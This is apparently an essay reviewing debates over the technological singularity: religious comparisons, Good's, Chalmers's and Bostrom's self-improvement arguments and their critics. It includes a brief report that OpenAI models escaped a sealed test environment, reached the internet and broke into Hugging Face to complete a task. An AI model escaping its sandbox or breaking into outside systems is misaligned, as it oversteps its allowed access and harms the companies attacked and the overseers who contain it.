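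Sterling seems to have expected something to remain after the party. Four days later he wrote that coders who encountered Claude Code were declaring "en masse" that they must stop being typists of software and become organisers of context, branding visionaries and designers. He thought the old tradition of design was passing into a "surprisingly different system" rather than dying. He had also noticed how thoroughly language models had absorbed science fiction, reporting that when asked for a parody of Bruce Sterling, "they can slop-out quite a good one".

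## The comparison with religion, and the slide between two meanings

In 2013 Bruce Sterling wrote that there would be no "AI Rapture", using a comparison that critics had been making since the 1990s. Many American evangelicals believe that in the Rapture Christ will take the faithful up to heaven and leave everybody else behind. The comparison is usually a joke, but several writers have built a serious argument on it. They say the singularity offers a god, a day of judgement and eternal life to people who don't go to church, and that this is a reason to distrust it.

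### "The Rapture for nerds"

The joke is usually traced to *The Cassini Division*, a 1998 novel by the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod. *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, a review by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, quotes it as "the Rapture for nerds". Believers were using a similar word, "techno-rapture", at about the same time. The novelists Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross later titled a book *The Rapture of the Nerds*. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), a discussion on the WELL, a reader was sure they had seen the phrase before, and another member replied that MacLeod had used it, "approximately".

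MacLeod's plot doesn't help the people who quote him against the singularity, because the nerds in his book are right and get their Rapture. The heroine's job is to protect everybody else from what they have become. After reading the novel, the economist Robin Hanson told a mailing list of fellow enthusiasts, in *MacLeod's Cassini Division* (2000), that "people like us are clearly the bad guys". MacLeod was mocking the people who wanted a singularity, not arguing that it couldn't happen.

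### A god, a date and a new body

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, made an early serious version of the argument. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) described six beliefs that he called "cybernetic totalism". The first is that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, and the second is that people are nothing more than such patterns. Lanier called the sixth the eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world. It holds that computers will soon become masters of matter and life, perhaps around 2020, and that being human afterwards will be impossible or unrecognisable. He called this an "eschatological cataclysm". Sterling, whose reply to Lanier was among those Edge published, used the same two words in 2013.

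Lanier relied mostly on the people he knew, writing that many of his friends and colleagues believed some version of the doctrine. He also thought faith was filling a gap in their reasoning. Somebody has to write the software that starts the process, but nobody had shown any sign of being able to, so believers hoped it would evolve by itself. Lanier joked that Darwin was their deus ex machina. He compared attempts to prove that a computer could be sentient with attempts to prove that God exists, though he admitted that his own refusal to extend empathy to computers was also a matter of faith.

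Kurzweil answered him in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. He agreed with at least one of the six objections, the one against people who treat subjective experience as unreal or unimportant, so even the best-known believer did not hold the whole creed.

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci made the comparison more systematically in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. He compared popular science books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He found that in both, people feel trapped in a corrupt world and a failing body, and expect a new world soon, where they will have a new body that doesn't die. This is good evidence about those books, whose authors promise mind uploading, but it doesn't extend to everybody who thinks machines might design machines.

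*There and Back Again* follows the same hopes through fiction. It argues that science fiction rejected uploading and technological immortality in the 1980s and returned to them in the twenty-first century, and it gives Stross's novel *Accelerando* as an example of a book that encourages belief. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Stross on Singularity*, Stross complains of email from readers of the novel who take him for a "fire-breathing extropian zealot" (the Extropians were a transhumanist group of the 1990s). He responds by comparing such beliefs to belief in Santa Claus.

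*Three arguments against the singularity* (Stross, 2011) deals with artificial intelligence, uploading and the idea that people already live in a simulation. Stross thought uploading was not obviously impossible, but that it would set off an enormous theological dispute if it became plausible. A week later he traced singularity thinking back to Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox librarian who thought humanity's common task was to use science to raise the dead.

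Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave the fullest and funniest version of the argument in a talk in Zagreb, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). He says you can judge a strange idea by examining the arguments for it (the inside view) or by looking at the people who make them (the outside view). He imagines visitors in robes who live in a remote compound, speak in unison and argue that a UFO is coming. He thinks you should turn them away even though you can't refute their case.

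Cegłowski then calls the belief in superintelligence "Religion 2.0". The machine is all-powerful and all-knowing, and it is either benevolent or the Devil. Believers feel that they have to act now, and they need money. He counts four separate ways in which the machine might make people immortal:

- Medical nanotechnology keeps the body young.
- A scan lets the mind live on in a computer.
- The machine rebuilds the dead from records and from other people's memories.
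- If the world is already a simulation, whoever runs it may have kept backups.

He says no other belief system offers four kinds of scientifically proven immortality. The comparison still circulates. In June 2026, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended the talk to new readers.

The most recent book to make the comparison is Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025). Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, sees an ideology of salvation in the technology industry's plans for the future. He argues that this ideology turns every problem into a technical one, suits companies that need endless growth, and promises escape from ordinary limits, including death. The chapter on Kurzweil, "Machines of Loving Grace," covers his forecasts and his record.

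All five authors describe the apocalyptic reading. Lanier, Stross and Cegłowski also argue about what software can do. Those arguments don't depend on the religious one, so they need separate treatment.

### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by its origin. Stross's piece on Fyodorov invites this mistake. The person who shared the piece in *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, a discussion thread, wondered whether it was more than guilt by association. The thread also contains an apt comparison: Pythagoras was a vegetarian, so must all geometers be vegetarians?

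The claim at issue is causal. Whether AI can keep speeding up AI research, and by how much, depends on algorithms, chips and how hard the next discovery is. The answer does not depend on Fyodorov's ideas or on whether people in California want to live for ever.

An idea's resemblance to religion doesn't settle whether it is true, and neither does its ancestry. Cegłowski's own talk contains an example. He compares present-day theorists of the mind with the alchemists, whose attempts to turn base metals into gold were full of mysticism. Yet he says that if you sent Isaac Newton a modern chemistry textbook, Newton would find that people had done it. The gold comes out radioactive, and the same physics also produced a metal that can destroy a city. The alchemists had the wrong theory and wanted gold too much, but transmutation was possible.

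Cegłowski opens with another example. Before the first atomic test in 1945, somebody asked whether the bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. The idea sounded like the Book of Revelation, but the physicists at Los Alamos still worked out whether the reaction could sustain itself, and found a satisfactory margin of safety. He thinks they could be confident because the laws of nuclear reactions were simple and fairly well understood. Nobody has comparable laws for AI research, which is a reason to be uncertain about both predictions of a singularity and dismissals of it.

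The outside view is harder to dismiss, because it can be a respectable argument from experience. Groups of excited people have predicted the end of the world many times and have been wrong every time. Someone who knows nothing else about a new prediction of this sort should give it a low probability. But that probability depends on which earlier cases you compare the prediction with. The scientists at Los Alamos would have failed Cegłowski's visitor test, because they also lived in a remote compound, felt great urgency, needed a great deal of money and believed that they were about to change history.

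The low probability is also only a starting point. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen asks how likely each step of the argument is. He would accept any probability from 0.1 to 0.9 for the step about artificial intelligence, but would find it hard to take 0.01 seriously. That much confidence would require a deep insight into how human thought works and how it compares with computing. Nielsen doesn't think anyone has that insight, and observing how believers behave doesn't provide it.

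The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, published a reply to Cegłowski, *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (Gray, 2017). Gray first goes through the inside arguments to see whether the core idea is right and then discusses how people conduct such debates, which seems the right order.

### What the comparison is good for

The comparison with religion can help a listener judge how much to trust people who say the singularity is coming, although it can't refute their claim. If someone would believe in the singularity whether or not it was coming, their belief is no evidence that it is. Their arguments may still be sound, but a listener has to check them instead of relying on the speaker's confidence.

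Kurzweil is the clearest case. He was born in 1948, so he would be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for the singularity, and he hopes not to die. This gives him an unusually strong reason to want his forecast to be right, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong. In 2010 he graded his own predictions and gave himself 86 per cent. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, some independent estimates were much lower. Independent assessments are therefore a better guide to his record than his own.

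Since the self-improvement reading doesn't need immortality, a critic can put that hope down to wishful thinking and leave the feedback loop untouched.

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is very different, because it contains no equivalent of heaven. His remark that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early does sound like a promise of salvation, but his reasoning doesn't rely on it. The argument would be equally strong or weak if a pessimist had made it.

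Wishful thinking is also a poor explanation for people who fear the singularity. Cegłowski accounts for them by saying that the machine may turn out to be the Devil, and that it flatters rich men to imagine themselves as Batman. He may be partly right. But if hope and dread are both signs of religion, it is hard to think of any feeling a believer could have that would count against the diagnosis.

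Religious movements that announce a date often have to move it, and the predicted date of the singularity has moved too. In the late 1990s the Extropians expected it around 2027. By 2014 the usual date was closer to 2045, so the prediction had slipped by about eighteen years in roughly fifteen. Lanier's friends had talked of 2020. Kurzweil is an exception, having kept to the same dates since 2005. These changes are a good reason to ignore the next date but a weaker reason to reject the mechanism, because a person can correctly describe how something will happen and still get the date wrong.

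The comparison is most useful on politics. Lanier wrote that he saw "no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility", since particular people will cause whatever happens. He was less afraid of robots than of a world in which only the rich could buy something close to immortality. Cegłowski grew up with communist promises that everyone would be happy once the world had been fixed, and he heard the same promise in California, which was very rich but had the highest poverty rate in the United States. He quoted a line about people who contemplate the infinite instead of fixing the drains, and then die of cholera. He also imagined the bomb-makers worrying so much about the atmosphere that they forgot they were making nuclear weapons.

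These complaints are about priorities and hold even if the feedback loop works. They matter more if it does, because somebody will own the machines.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raises a political worry without comparing the singularity to religion. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he credits Kurzweil with knowing that exponential curves eventually flatten. But where Kurzweil sees steady progress with occasional setbacks, Aaronson sees a few fragile victories against a background of "malice, stupidity, and greed". If the singularity does come, he expects frequent outages and terrible customer service, but he thinks people could wreck civilisation first.

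### How critics slide

Showing that the apocalypse is silly does not refute the feedback loop, but a writer who has done the first may think he has also done the second. Stross's essay is an example. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) quotes his conclusion that there will be no hard take-off, no slow take-off and no "AI-mediated exponential outburst". He expects machines that attend to people's needs and have no separate self. He says such a machine is no more likely to try to raise its own intelligence than your right hand is to grow a motorcycle and ride off without you.

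That is a good argument against a machine that wakes up and pursues its own plans. It doesn't rule out the "slow take-off" that Stross also rejects, because a machine with no self can still do research that somebody asks for. If an AI laboratory owns the machine, it will use it to build a better AI system. The machine doesn't have to want that system, just as a hand doesn't have to want a motorcycle for a person to build one with it.

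The transhumanist Michael Anissimov gave a blunter answer to the claim that nobody wants AIs that try to bootstrap themselves. He wrote that "WE want AIs that do", and that if one country shut the work down, its supporters would go to another. The New Atlantis, a journal critical of transhumanism, reported this with some alarm and said it brought Bond villains to mind. It's fair to find this creepy, but it does show that some people want such machines.

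Cegłowski slides in a similar way. To explain the runaway, he tells a story about a robot that writes jokes. Its makers go home on Friday, it spends the weekend improving the part of itself that is good at improving, and by Monday it is tens of thousands of times funnier than any human and everybody dies laughing. He calls this a caricature, meant to vaccinate his audience. Later he objects that real AI comes from pouring huge amounts of data into fairly simple neural networks, and that a trained network has no part that can be tweaked to make it better, short of training it again.

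This answers the idea that an AI could improve itself over a weekend. But a company that trains a new system every few months with the old one's help has a feedback loop that runs through the retraining he describes. That loop would be slower than his joke robot and might stall, but he hasn't given a reason why it can't exist. He also called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", completely inaccessible to experiment with the technology of the day. That was reasonable in 2016, but ten years later AI companies can measure how much of their own research AI does.

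### A singularity with lakes in it

Cegłowski's favourite example of a believer who had begun to behave like an imaginary superintelligence was Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and now runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Altman has since done more than almost anybody to weaken the meaning of "singularity", so that it can describe something an ordinary person might not notice.

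Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The rest is much calmer. "This is how the singularity goes: wonders become routine, and then table stakes," he writes. He predicts that in the 2030s people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. Whole classes of jobs will disappear, he says, but the world will grow rich quickly and people will adapt.

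Altman made a testable claim in the middle of the essay. Scientists were already reporting that AI made them two or three times more productive, he wrote, and the most significant use of AI might be to speed up AI research. If a laboratory could do ten years' work in one year, or in a month, he argued, the rate of progress would be very different. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said it was not the same as a system rewriting its own code without people. Fortune (2025) also noted this qualification and placed him among those who expect a slow takeoff, or at least a "slowish" one.

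This is the self-improvement reading at an early stage, but Altman gives it the name of the apocalyptic one. The name doesn't fit, because he describes acceleration without a break in history. He says that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". On an exponential curve that is true at every point, so it was as true in 1925 as in 2025, and nobody can tell from the curve that they have just passed an event horizon.

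The metaphor also conflicts with Altman's predictions. Vinge used it for a future that nobody can predict, but Altman goes on to predict that future, even saying that people will still swim in lakes. He can fairly say that life on the far side feels normal, because a traveller falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the horizon.

The essay also annoyed people who take the feedback loop seriously. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the word "gentle" but not to "singularity". He complained that Altman's essay tries to persuade readers that everything will be fine, when "very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine".

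Altman went further on 25 July 2026, on the podcast *Relentless*. *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi* (Küstür, 2026) places the passage nearly seventeen minutes into the episode "How to Start a Startup". The host, Ti Morse, had asked what drives the heads of technology companies and how that had changed in ten years. Altman said that something he used to discuss, not very seriously, at the lunch table was now happening: "We are now, like, in the singularity." He said he had been waiting for it his whole life and thought it would be "awesome for the world".

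The remark sounded more dramatic than it was because of its timing. A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from their sealed environment during an internal test of hacking skills, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get material that would help them complete the test. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Elon Musk responded to a post about recent advances, including the break-in, with "We are in the Singularity". *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026) quotes a more modest claim from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, that people are "standing in the foothills of the singularity".

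News reports then added the meaning that Altman had left out. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported that, by his account, AI had reached a threshold at which it can improve itself, with rapid progress that may be hard to control. None of the remarks it quotes is that definite. In the longer extracts in The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, Altman says that AI has been moving along an exponential curve with no single tipping point. A listener who knew the term only from Kurzweil's book would have thought he was announcing a rupture in human history.

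Altman also used the religious comparison against his competitors. He said the current fight was between AI authoritarianism and liberty, and warned against letting one model become "the machine god". He used the phrase to promote less centralised AI, whereas a critic such as Cegłowski would have used it against the whole industry.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had made a plainer statement in his newsletter two months earlier (Clark 2026, *Import AI 458*). He wrote that people might soon build an AI system smart enough to develop its own successor, and that this would start a process of recursive self-improvement that would utterly transform the economy. Clark has an obvious stake in the subject, and the step from self-improvement to a transformed economy is a large one, but he describes an event that will either happen or not.

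### The replies to Altman

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter disputed Altman's remark within a week, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They say the term has a precise meaning, taken from Vinge, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and improves itself so fast that people can no longer predict or control it. They argue that current systems do neither. A trained model's numbers are fixed before anybody uses it, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. Making a better one takes another training run, with data that people have selected, tens of thousands of chips and a lot of energy.

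They are right that Altman had not described what Vinge described, although Vinge's essay was broader than they suggest, since it also allowed for superhuman intelligence through better human brains. They are also right that people still start every round of improvement, which is a serious point about the premise that AI systems can do all the work of AI research.

The point about fixed numbers is weaker. A model can help build the next model without changing itself while running, just as a scientist can design a better computer chip without changing her own brain. Riemer and Peter concede that models already generate training data and write some of the code around them. With enough of this work, AI would be speeding up AI research even though each model's numbers stayed fixed.

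Other critics of the remark asked for more than the feedback loop requires. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a real singularity the AI would set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, whereas OpenAI's models were trying to complete a task people had assigned, and OpenAI could still shut them down. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus observes that people can still switch the systems off and that no age of abundance has arrived. Both are good replies to anyone who thinks history has ended. Marcus's best point is that none of the executives making these claims "has actually defined what they mean".

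### A test for criticisms

A reader can sort most objections by asking which premise of the argument each one denies, and whether the denial still makes sense after replacing "the singularity" with "AI speeding up AI research".

The objection that the singularity is a religion fails the first question because it denies no premise. The objection that the singularity won't make anyone immortal fails the second, because faster AI research doesn't mean eternal life. Cegłowski argues that an intelligent machine might not bother to improve itself, since his room-mate was the cleverest person he had ever met and spent his days playing *World of Warcraft*. That could well be true of a machine left to itself, but the objection also fails the second question because a laboratory can assign the work.

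An objection may also concern what comes after the feedback loop rather than the loop itself. Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) divides the subject into an explosion thesis, an unfriendliness thesis and an inevitability thesis. Cegłowski attacks the unfriendliness thesis when he doubts that a brilliant machine could care only about making paper clips. If he is right, the machines may be friendlier than Bostrom fears, but they may still arrive just as quickly.

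Some objections pass. Aaronson's does, because a war or a collapse would stop AI research along with everything else. But it is a reason to expect the loop to be interrupted, and doesn't count against the loop if neither happens. Lanier's argument about software passes more directly, and he asked readers to judge it separately from his views on religion and consciousness. He had noticed that indexing the files on his laptop took about an hour in 1990 and all night in 2000, although the newer laptop was faster in every respect. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks, and many problems become more than twice as hard when they double in size.

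Lanier also thought that, in every known example, the parts of a system that can change quickly can't change very much. Germs adapt quickly to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. In AI research, this would mean that machines might find small improvements very fast but large ones hardly faster than people do. Lanier was writing about the software of 2000, when programs broke if a single character was wrong, and he offered the idea as a possible trade-off rather than a law. It still contradicts a premise that the self-improvement reading needs, and people can judge whether it is true without comparing the singularity to religion.

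## Whether intelligence can feed on itself

If Lanier is right about the trade-off between fast changes and large ones, the argument for an intelligence explosion would fail at its central step, in which a machine designs a better machine. I. J. Good thought this step followed from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine, because designing machines is one of the things such a machine would do better than people.

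The science fiction writer Ted Chiang attacked this kind of reasoning in a 2021 essay for *The New Yorker*. According to The Mac Observer's *The Singularity: Can Computers Make Themselves Smarter?*, he compared the singularity to the ontological argument, which tries to prove that God exists from the definition of God. The comparison is fair up to a point, because Good derived the machine's talent for design from a definition. But he claimed that better machines would follow if somebody built one, not that the definition brings the machine into existence.

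### Good's inference with the gaps filled in

The philosopher David Chalmers gave Good's argument its most careful form in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). In his reconstruction, if people build a machine more intelligent than they are, it will be better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any they could have designed. Since people designed the first machine, the second will be more intelligent than the first, and it can do the same.

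If more intelligent systems are better designers, each machine can produce a better one indefinitely, but the total gain may still be small. Suppose the first new machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the next 5 per cent more intelligent than that, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. No machine in the series will ever be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the original system. If every machine is instead 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain.

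Chalmers therefore states the premises that Good left out. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

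By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades. He chose these ranges to be cautious. He wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

He defends the premise that there will be AI by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. His step from AI to AI+ relies on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction doesn't qualify, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Machine learning probably does, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

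The step from AI+ to AI++ rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If that is true, a 10 per cent gain produces another 10 per cent gain, and the gains can't shrink from one generation to the next. The thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++.

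The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller gains would reach a limit. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that he had defined each step as at least a certain size. This answers the logical objection but, as Chalmers acknowledged, leaves open whether real systems will take steps that large.

All three premises also carry the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers puts defeaters in a wider list of obstacles:

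- **Structural obstacles.** Humans may already be near the upper limit of intelligence, or unable to build anything cleverer than themselves, or the gains may diminish.
- **Correlation obstacles.** Machines may get much better at designing machines without getting better at anything else that people care about.
- **Manifestation obstacles.** These are the defeaters. A disaster or a shortage of resources may stop the work, or nobody may want to do it, or somebody may forbid it.

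Chalmers thought a lack of will, or active prevention, was the most likely of these. Bruce Sterling's remark that a singularity has no business model fits this category, as does the steel cage he imagined for Mr. Singularity. Both are compatible with the idea that intelligence could feed on itself. Cadets and staff at West Point agreed in a discussion with Chalmers that the American government would probably not prevent such research, since that would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first.

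### Turing and the average human

Chalmers offers little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He points out that a fairly small difference in design ability seems to produce a large difference in what gets designed. Alan Turing, for example, could design a computer, while an average human designs nothing of importance. If anything, Chalmers thinks, a 10 per cent gain would lead to another of more than 10 per cent.

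Thorstad has two replies. One is that Turing's work is a single point at the very start of a curve, when the easy discoveries were still there to make. Sceptics accept that progress was once easy but deny that it will stay easy through a long series of self-improvements, and one early observation can't show that it will.

His other reply is that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design computers. Replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" throughout doesn't rescue the example, because Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything. It is also odd to call the gap between Turing and everybody else small when the evidence for its size is that he could design computers and they couldn't.

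Both replies succeed, which leaves the thesis unsupported but not disproved. Chalmers also argues, as a fallback, that speed might bring about much of the predicted change even if intelligence soon stopped rising. He imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in years. That being would need no insight beyond the reach of a human physicist, but it would have to do without the experiments, because faster thinking doesn't make them run any faster.

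### Bostrom's fraction

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) replaces the proportionality thesis with a formula, which Thorstad sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to make the system one unit more intelligent than it is now.

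The formula predicts nothing until somebody says how the two quantities change. Suppose that the system does its own design work, so that optimization power rises in step with its intelligence, *I*. There are then several possibilities:

- If recalcitrance also rises in step with *I*, the two cancel out, and intelligence grows by the same amount every year.
- If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. This may still be quite slow.
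- If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, falls as 1/*I*, where *I* is the system's intelligence. In his worked example, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months.

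He bases this assumption on Moore's law. If a system's capacity doubles every eighteen months while the people working on it put in roughly the same effort, each period adds twice as many units of capacity as the one before. The effort per unit therefore halves with each doubling.

Thorstad says that this misreads the history, because the effort was not constant. The research needed to double chip capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chip capacity is also not the same as intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

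How intelligence relates to hardware matters much more here than the rise in effort. Effort per doubling rose eighteenfold, but recalcitrance is effort per unit. Each doubling adds twice as many transistors as the last, so the effort per additional transistor fell enormously. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, Bostrom would be nearly right. If each doubling of transistors adds the same fixed amount of intelligence, recalcitrance rose, and Thorstad is right. We can't use the history of chips to settle the disagreement without first choosing a unit of intelligence.

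Thorstad also examines Bostrom's five more specific reasons for expecting recalcitrance to stay low. He finds three of them plausible but thinks Bostrom concludes too much from them. Engineers could simplify the first computer emulation of a brain, run a system on more hardware, or give it the whole Library of Congress to learn from, which Thorstad notes humanity already has. These would all help, but Bostrom doesn't show that they would help enough, or for long enough, to produce a superintelligence.

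Bostrom's remaining reasons are that one clever insight might be enough, and that progress might take off once a system's own reasoning became the main source of its improvement. Thorstad says these reasons restate the hope behind the singularity. That is a fair description of the book's argument, though people can now look for evidence of the second reason.

### An octopus, a squirrel and the Moon

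Some critics think no unit of intelligence can work, because intelligence is not a quantity that a machine could have more of. François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that believers in the singularity picture intelligence as a brain in a jar that someone could make smarter without changing its surroundings. He thinks intelligence is always tied to a body, an environment and a particular set of problems. Octopuses and humans are each good at their own way of life, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days.

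Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method does better than chance across all possible problems. He concluded from this that general intelligence does not exist. He also wrote that if a good brain were enough to take over the world, people with extraordinary IQs would have done so.

Yudkowsky replied to the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He answers the theorem by arguing that "all possible problems" includes worlds with no patterns in them. He illustrates this with Laplace's rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the chance of another head as (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), which is about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails.

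Laplace's rule works for a coin with any bias, and if the coin is fair, it predicts almost as well as assuming fairness from the start. But it doesn't use the order of the heads and tails. A person is more general than the rule, because a person who sees HTTHTTHTT will soon predict every toss, while the rule only converges on a one-third chance of heads. Yudkowsky's example of greater generality is that humans can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't. So it makes sense to call one method more general than another without claiming that either works in every conceivable universe.

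He also argues convincingly that human geniuses reveal little about what a different kind of mind could do, just as the best chimpanzees reveal little about the prospects for space travel. Einstein had much the same kind of brain as everybody else, not one a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster.

Yudkowsky is less convincing when he argues from AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go from scratch in three days and overtook everything people had learned about the game. He sees no strong reason why a machine couldn't overtake people at science in the same way. But a Go program can play an enormous number of games against itself and find out at once who won. Most scientists have to wait for results from the real world, which is what Chollet meant by saying that intelligence depends on its environment. Yudkowsky rightly says that needing some experience doesn't mean needing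 a lot of it, but that doesn't show that a little would be enough.

AI research lies somewhere between Go and biology. Its experiments run on computers, which often score the results automatically, but each one uses chips and takes time.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, attacked the idea of a scale of intelligence more broadly in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, also in 2017. He says many people imagine intelligence as something like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end, a genius further up and a superintelligence louder still. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, but nobody can do it. A squirrel remembers where it has hidden several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it isn't very good at anything else a human would call clever.

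Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, and that AI will produce many strange kinds of mind instead of one enormous mind. He also predicts trade-offs, pointing out that no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task, although machines as a class can.

That example supports the other side's argument rather well. A factory doesn't need one machine that can do everything, and neither does an AI laboratory. If one system wrote code, another chose experiments and a third checked the results, together they could speed up AI research without any of them being "smarter than humans" in general. Kelly's own list of possible minds includes one that can create a greater mind, which can then create an even greater one.

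Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* finds Kelly's case unconvincing, but philosophers have since stated his main point better. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects a single scale of intelligence. If machine intelligence is strange, even a very capable system will sometimes fail at something that looks obvious, so such a failure doesn't prove the system is stupid. Equally, a brilliant score on one kind of test is no reason to expect brilliance elsewhere, so a believer in the singularity can't go straight from "better at programming" to "better at everything".

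### An explosion without intelligence

Chalmers anticipated the problem. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard him present the argument and complained, in a piece published by IEET, that Chalmers wouldn't define AI, AI+ or AI++, "a pretty grave sin" in a philosophy talk. Chalmers does define them in his 2010 paper, but only by comparison with humans and mice, and he assumes that some measure of intelligence exists.

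Chalmers concedes that the result can depend on the choice of measure. Suppose a measure of machine intelligence doubles with every generation, going 1, 2, 4, 8. Its base-2 logarithm describes the same machines but goes 0, 1, 2, 3, rising by the same amount each generation.

He then restates the argument without the word "intelligence". It requires only a capacity that amplifies itself, which he calls G. An increase in G must bring at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. People must also be able to create a system with more G than they have, and G must correlate with some other capacity, H, that people care about. G might be programming ability, and H some kind of scientific reasoning.

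This is an improvement because it replaces a quarrel about a word with questions that people can investigate. The questions are still hard to answer, because nobody can tell in advance whether a given capacity amplifies itself, and H may not rise with G. Chalmers thinks an explosion in the capacity to do science is more plausible than one in the capacity to be happy.

A teacher in an audience at Berkeley gave Chalmers a good test case. A superteacher would be somebody who teaches better than every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably be a 'teaching explosion'". Nobody believes this argument, though it has the same form as Good's. Chalmers suggests that the proportionality thesis fails for teaching, since a teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't turn out pupils who are 10 per cent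 better at teaching, and pupils' brains have limits that no teacher can remove.

Chiang's essay makes a similar argument about IQ. Plenty of people have an IQ of 130 and some have 160, he says, yet none of them has been able to raise another person's from 70 to 100. The Intrinsic Perspective's *superintelligence is a free lunch* quotes the passage and, though also sceptical, calls it relatively simplistic. The argument holds for people, who can't redesign a brain, but engineers can change nearly everything about an AI system and retrain it from scratch.

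*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a reply to Chiang, argues that a teacher with an IQ of 300 might struggle to produce a pupil with 350, but that a pupil with 301 is easier to imagine, and fifty such steps would reach 350. This overlooks McDermott's objection that each step may be smaller or harder than the last, in which case the fiftieth may never come.

### The compiler that improves itself once

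Chiang's best example is the compiler, a program that improves itself. A compiler translates source code, the code that programmers write, into instructions that a computer can run. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can translate its own source code.

Suppose a programmer writes the source code for a new compiler that knows many tricks for making programs run faster. The only compiler available to translate it is an old one that knows none of them. The process then goes like this:

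1. The old compiler translates the new source code. The result, version A, knows all the tricks and produces fast programs. But A itself runs slowly, because the old compiler built it. Say it takes ten minutes to do a job.
2. The programmer gives A its own source code to translate. A applies its tricks to itself and produces version B, which does the same job in five minutes. The compiler has doubled its own speed.
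3. The programmer gives B the same source code. B knows exactly the same tricks as A, so it produces another copy of B. Nothing improves, and nothing will improve however often the programmer repeats the step.

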